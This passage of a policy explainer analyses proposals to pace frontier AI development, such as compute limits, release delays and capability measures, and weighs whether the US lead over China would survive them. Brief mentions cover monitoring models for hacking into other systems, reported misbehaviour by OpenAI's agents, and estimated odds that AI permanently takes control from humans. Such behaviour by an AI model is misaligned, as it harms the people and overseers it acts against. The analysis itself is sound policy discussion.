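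Zvi supports many of Amodei's measures but doubts that they would constrain companies much. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei rejects pausing partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, an objection that wouldn't apply to a pause that included them. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

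### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that an AI race could lead developers to neglect safety and could raise the risk of conflict. They added that even talk of a race can make cooperation harder, and can start one by convincing each side that the other is already racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to superintelligence in the way Americans described.

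Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made a similar case in November 2025. It described China's strategy as accepting models one to two years behind America's for about a decade while building up its chip industry, and trying to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. It argued that a government that expected superintelligence soon would not be so relaxed about the delay. Beijing's aim of spreading AI through 90 percent of key industries by 2030 fits this account.

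But a country can stay close behind without trying to win. Chinese models trailed by about half a year in 2026, less than the one to two years given in the blog. A dangerous model from a close follower would be just as dangerous even if its government weren't racing. China's motives matter more for how it would respond to an American slowdown. A follower that mainly wants useful, cheap technology has less reason to overtake a leader that slows down than one that believes the winner takes everything.

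A mistaken belief about a rival can change behaviour, as it did in the American missile build-up of the late 1950s. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expecting a rival to race can be enough to make a company race. There is no equally clear case in AI yet, because outsiders can't separate the effect of race talk from that of real competition. But AI developers could make the same kind of mistake, since they can't see each other's unreleased models and published estimates of the American lead vary widely.

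### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered the US government to use for AI. The executives run or help run Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

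The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
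- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies will also meet to set common standards, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

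The accord covers only part of Amodei's first step, because it does not require that outside auditors get the same access as employees. It omits the speed limits in his second step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, Trump again described a contest with one winner and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The companies did get a forum, backed by the president, for agreeing on safety standards, and they could later use it to discuss speed.

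### The talks between Trump and Xi

At a summit in Beijing in May, the American and Chinese governments first agreed to hold talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. These points appear in both the American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and a short notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua, titled *Urgent* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel. It could help stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

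Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but didn't say which, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government included this in its written statements.

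Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* shows how such talks can go wrong. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the American delegation was made up of technical experts, while the Chinese one included political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings also lists questions the new dialogue still has to settle, including how it relates to export controls. The export-control question is especially difficult because Amodei wants both cooperation and tighter controls, and Beijing sees the controls as the real purpose of the plan.

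### Amodei asks for a legal speed limit

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, in which he asked Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before developing more capable models. Under his proposal, the government could block models it judged unsafe. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

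The limit on self-improvement is the most specific attempt to control the speed of AI development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Over the six generations of models in Häggström's example, the required waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, far more than Anthropic's voluntary waits. The total is at least as long as Amodei's upper estimate of the American lead over China, although companies could continue other work while they waited.

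### How would anyone measure a limit?

The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would agree on the limit and raise it only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

The two kinds of limit affect a lead differently. Suppose one company is a month ahead of another. If both must wait 90 days between models, the leader stays a month ahead. If both must stop at the same level of capability, the follower catches up a month after the leader stops, unless the leader has already shown that it can safely continue. Under a capability limit, a leader therefore has to do its safety work early to keep its lead.

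Any limit also needs a measure that rivals can trust. The New Indian Express objects to Amodei's comparison of his speed limit to the SALT agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words or pieces of words, where the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next,

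perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a chosen text without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could make a model worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at its work.

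Kaplan also expects a perplexity limit to push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The limit could therefore leave a major source of progress unrestricted.

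## Could the United States slow down without losing its lead?

The usual argument against slowing down is that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake. If the United States is seven months ahead and runs at half speed, it makes six months of progress a year while China makes 12. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and runs out after 14 months. For a leader running at a fraction f of its normal speed,

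months until the lead runs out = lead / (1 − f)

This is correct only if China's speed doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk examined that assumption in December 2026 and concluded that the United States could probably slow down and stay ahead, even without an agreement with China. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, had reached a similar conclusion in October through different reasoning.

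### Copying can't take a follower past the leader

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another, sheltered from the wind. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't quickly imitate the leaders.

A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but it has to overtake by its own efforts. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would have less left to copy as they got closer, so they might need about 13 months to overtake, rather than seven. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a similar estimate of about a year.

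| American speed | How long the lead lasts if China's speed stays the same | How long it lasts if China must overtake by its own efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 52 months |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that what Chinese developers have already copied gives them no lasting help. They would keep the data and methods, so the truth is probably between the two columns. They would also be close behind US developers long before overtaking them.

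Recent delays in China show that the pace of its AI developers isn't fixed. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power.

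Kyle Chan of Brookings explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that restrictions on distillation and on rented chips affect different stages of training. Limits on distillation soon slow the later stages, which refine a model for particular tasks. Losing rented chips mainly affects pretraining, so it delays the next flagship models.

These reports rely partly on anonymous sources, and Chinese companies are adapting. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.4 in November and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. The delays came from American restrictions, not an American slowdown, but a slowdown would also leave Chinese developers with fewer new American models to learn from.

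### Limits on compute

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American companies face limits on the compute they use for development or on their use of AI to automate research. Under the rule that a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds 3.25 months, so halving American developers' compute would cut a seven-month lead to just under four. ChinaTalk likewise expects such limits to shrink the lead but not eliminate it.

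That calculation assumes a single cut, after which compute grows as fast as before. A law that limited the growth of compute would reduce the lead more. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the speed of progress, so the lead would shrink by six months every year.

Even a single cut in compute could shrink the lead more once AI does much of the research, because a company with less compute can run fewer AI researchers. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, halving a company's compute slows its research by about 30 percent. That would erase a seven-month lead in about two years if China's speed stayed the same.

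### Holding models back before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep building models but wait longer to release them. Suppose American companies, which are seven months ahead, wait six months to release each model instead of releasing it as soon as it is ready. The effect depends on how much progress Chinese developers lose by getting American models later.

| Progress China loses | Actual American lead | Gap between released models |
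|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |

The actual lead doesn't shrink in any of these cases. If fast-following is worth about six months and depends entirely on released models, even the public gap stays the same. In practice, ideas also spread through researchers who change jobs, and hackers can steal unreleased models, so China would probably lose less than six months.

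A government could combine the two policies. If a release delay cost China three months, it would roughly make up for halving American compute.

### How would a government pace development?

AI Futures Project published four options shortly after employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026.

| Option | What companies would have to do |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their compute to serve customers |
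| Minimum shares of compute | Use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research |
| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research |
| Limit on risk | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a level such as 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors |

The second option would leave only 5 percent of compute for making models more capable. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish most of the code and results from their safety compute. A company that secretly used that compute to improve its models would then also help its competitors.

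AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option and move towards the risk limit, using the second or third option along the way. A fixed share of compute adds most of its extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. Slowing down later is more valuable, because the danger is greater and the models can do more of the safety work. A risk limit could allow for this, but companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

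Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also wants several methods in sequence: limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they can make at a time. Unlike AI Futures Project, he opposes a pause, because the United States might have to resume from a worse position. He thinks companies could easily get around input limits. But he expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, whether or not China does the same, and worries that they will just shut down a company or two if nobody has prepared a better method.

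All of these plans need nearly every leading company to take part. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) warn that if even one major developer refuses, almost as much risk remains. They want companies to agree on what counts as pacing and how to check it, and they want the government to make the agreement binding.

### How much would each slowdown delay AI?

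In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that companies publish how they use their compute and have independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then limit capability research to 15 percent of their compute. In their example, a company currently uses 64 percent for this research.

The table compares their estimate of the delay with Lifland's (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For the waiting periods, the first figure is the delay before AI can fully automate AI research, and the second is the delay before it can do nearly all white-collar work.

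| Slowdown | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks, then 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | 2 months, then 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Limiting capability research to 15 percent of compute | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Anthropic has adopted the measures in the first two rows, although it has promised the 14-day wait only as an experiment. Lifland thinks the estimate for the late pretraining run is slightly too low. The third row is the limit that Amodei wants Congress to impose. The estimated delay is much shorter than the waits added together, because companies can do other work while they wait. It would fit within a seven-month lead.

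The 15 percent limit could use up the whole US lead unless China slowed down too. Cutting capability research from 64 to 15 percent of compute is about two halvings, which would delay progress by almost seven months under the simple rule. The estimated delay is longer, at a year, which is about how long AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if the United States stopped.

These estimates are very uncertain, and all three researchers publish with AI Futures Project, so the two sources aren't independent. Astral Codex Ten gave a more reassuring estimate in 2025, arguing that a tenfold compute advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years and that safety rules would cost too little to matter. The claim about safety rules is more plausible for testing and reporting requirements than for strict limits on compute.

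### The advantage that pacing doesn't use up

Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead because its main advantage is compute. A company that does less research still has its chips, and can use them to serve customers, improve security or speed up again later.

A leading American developer has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, so it could match that developer's research compute with 29 percent of its own. If it used twice as much as the Chinese developer, it would still have 43 percent left for safety and security, and by his rule its research would be about 1.4 times as fast. But if fast-following helps the Chinese developer as much as doubling its chips would, the two would advance at the same speed. The American lead would then stay the same, whereas Parrack suggests it would grow.

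Parrack says that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. This argument is strong while the models are close in ability but weaker if China gets ahead, because many copies of a weaker model can't necessarily do what one stronger model can.

Parrack also argues that racing wastes time. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace prevented such failures, it might slow overall progress only slightly. The time saved could plausibly make up for a waiting period of two or three months, but not for a year's delay.

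### What if China pools its chips?

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. One is that China might combine its chips in a single project while American companies remain separate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. According to the paper, China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which use about 100,000 chips, and possibly to do some larger runs.

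In the forecast by AI Futures Project, China has 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, and the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. That company would need 38 to 50 percent of its compute to match half of China's, but Parrack says each American frontier developer could do so with a small fraction of its own.

China would need time to pool its chips. Its leading developers were still separate in late 2026, and their chips are of different kinds and in different countries. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to gather. American companies could pool their chips too, but they compete fiercely and competition law limits their cooperation.

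### What if export controls fail?

The American advantage could also shrink if the controls fail. China imported about 90 advanced chipmaking machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. If it keeps importing at that rate, it could nearly or fully match the United States in making AI chips within a decade.

A decade is much longer than any of these slowdowns, so China's chipmaking isn't a strong reason to reject a one- or two-year pause or slowdown. In the meantime, Chinese developers may struggle to replace the American chips they lose. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can handle long training runs.

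The reply is much weaker if Washington loosens the chip controls, because China can put imported chips to use within months. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as undecided between strict enforcement and bargaining with China, and expects something in between. ChinaTalk thinks the November rule on rented chips could add six months to the American lead in compute, but only if the government enforces it. By the simple rule, losing a third of its most useful compute would set China's models back by about two months. If the government slowed American companies while selling China more chips, the United States would lose its lead faster than under either policy alone.

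### Could the United States speed up again in time?

Parrack's last objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead. AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This works only if Americans notice in time and can speed up quickly.

A milder slowdown is easier to correct than a pause because China gains less before the United States can respond. Suppose American developers need two months to notice that China is catching up and another three to train a better model. If they pause while China advances at normal speed, China gains five months during those five months. With a seven-month lead, the United States would therefore have to keep five months in reserve and could give up only two. If American developers worked at half speed instead, China would gain only 2.5 months, so the United States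 could give up 4.5 months of its lead, which would take nine months.

### What does a month of lead buy?

Greenblatt's plans for reducing the risk from misaligned AI differ in how much time developers can spend on safety. The table shows two of them alongside AI Futures Project's estimates.

| Who slows down | Time available for safety |
|---|---|
| The leading company alone (Greenblatt's Plan C) | 1 to 9 months, probably near the lower end |
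| The United States alone (AI Futures Project) | Up to about a year |
| The United States, with a lead secured by its government (Greenblatt's Plan B) | 1 to 3 years |
| The United States and China together (AI Futures Project) | Years, possibly decades |

Nobody has measured how much safer AI becomes with each month of slowing down. In an illustration by the AI Futures Project, racing leads to a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from humans. Limits on risk reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If those limits used up a full year of the US lead, each month would reduce the risk by an average of about three percentage points.

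The value of a month would depend on when developers used it and what they did with it. Anthropic counted the security issues that its six-week delay helped it fix, but that count doesn't measure how much less likely a misaligned model has become. Researchers can measure progress on security more easily than progress on controlling AI smarter than they are.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time its lead provides to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

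Others would rather build a bigger lead before any slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. They favor preparing ways to slow the most dangerous research while also extending the US lead over China.

### What could go wrong?

The most worrying possibility is that China is closer than it looks. American companies keep strong models for internal use, and a Chinese developer could do the same. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that startups such as Moonshot and Z.ai must keep releasing models to raise money, so this would be hard for them but easier for ByteDance, Alibaba or a government project.

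Qian thinks Americans often exaggerate China's hidden advantages, such as how much more data it has. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data with one another. These points answer fears about China's resources well, but they don't rule out that China has a secret model.

A slowdown could also backfire if a Chinese developer stole the best American model and overtook American companies while they were still moving slowly. But racing would give thieves an even stronger model to steal. AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman. The result depends on whether companies use the time to improve security.

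American companies would probably lose some revenue too, which could leave them less money for chips. ChinaTalk accepts this but doubts that all the lost sales would go to Chinese competitors. Limits on research compute might even raise revenue at first, because companies could use the freed compute to serve more customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company that shifts compute away from capability research increases the share serving customers from 19 to 51 percent.

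Leavy thinks the greater danger is in open-weight models, where China already leads. He notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and argues that Amodei's safety rules would stop American companies from competing. His objection applies to rules on releasing weights but not to every form of pacing, since a government could limit compute for research and still let companies publish their models.

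A slowdown might also be hard to end well. An agency with power over the pace of AI could keep using that power after the reason for the slowdown had passed. Ending the limits suddenly could be dangerous, because companies would have gathered more chips in the meantime and could use them to train much stronger models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that this buildup leads to rapid progress only if the limits end abruptly and developers can catch up to where they would have been without them.

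*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore favors limits that rise over time at an adjustable rate. Raising them gradually would reduce the danger of a sudden jump, but if China were about to overtake the United States, the government would have to accept that jump or risk losing the lead.
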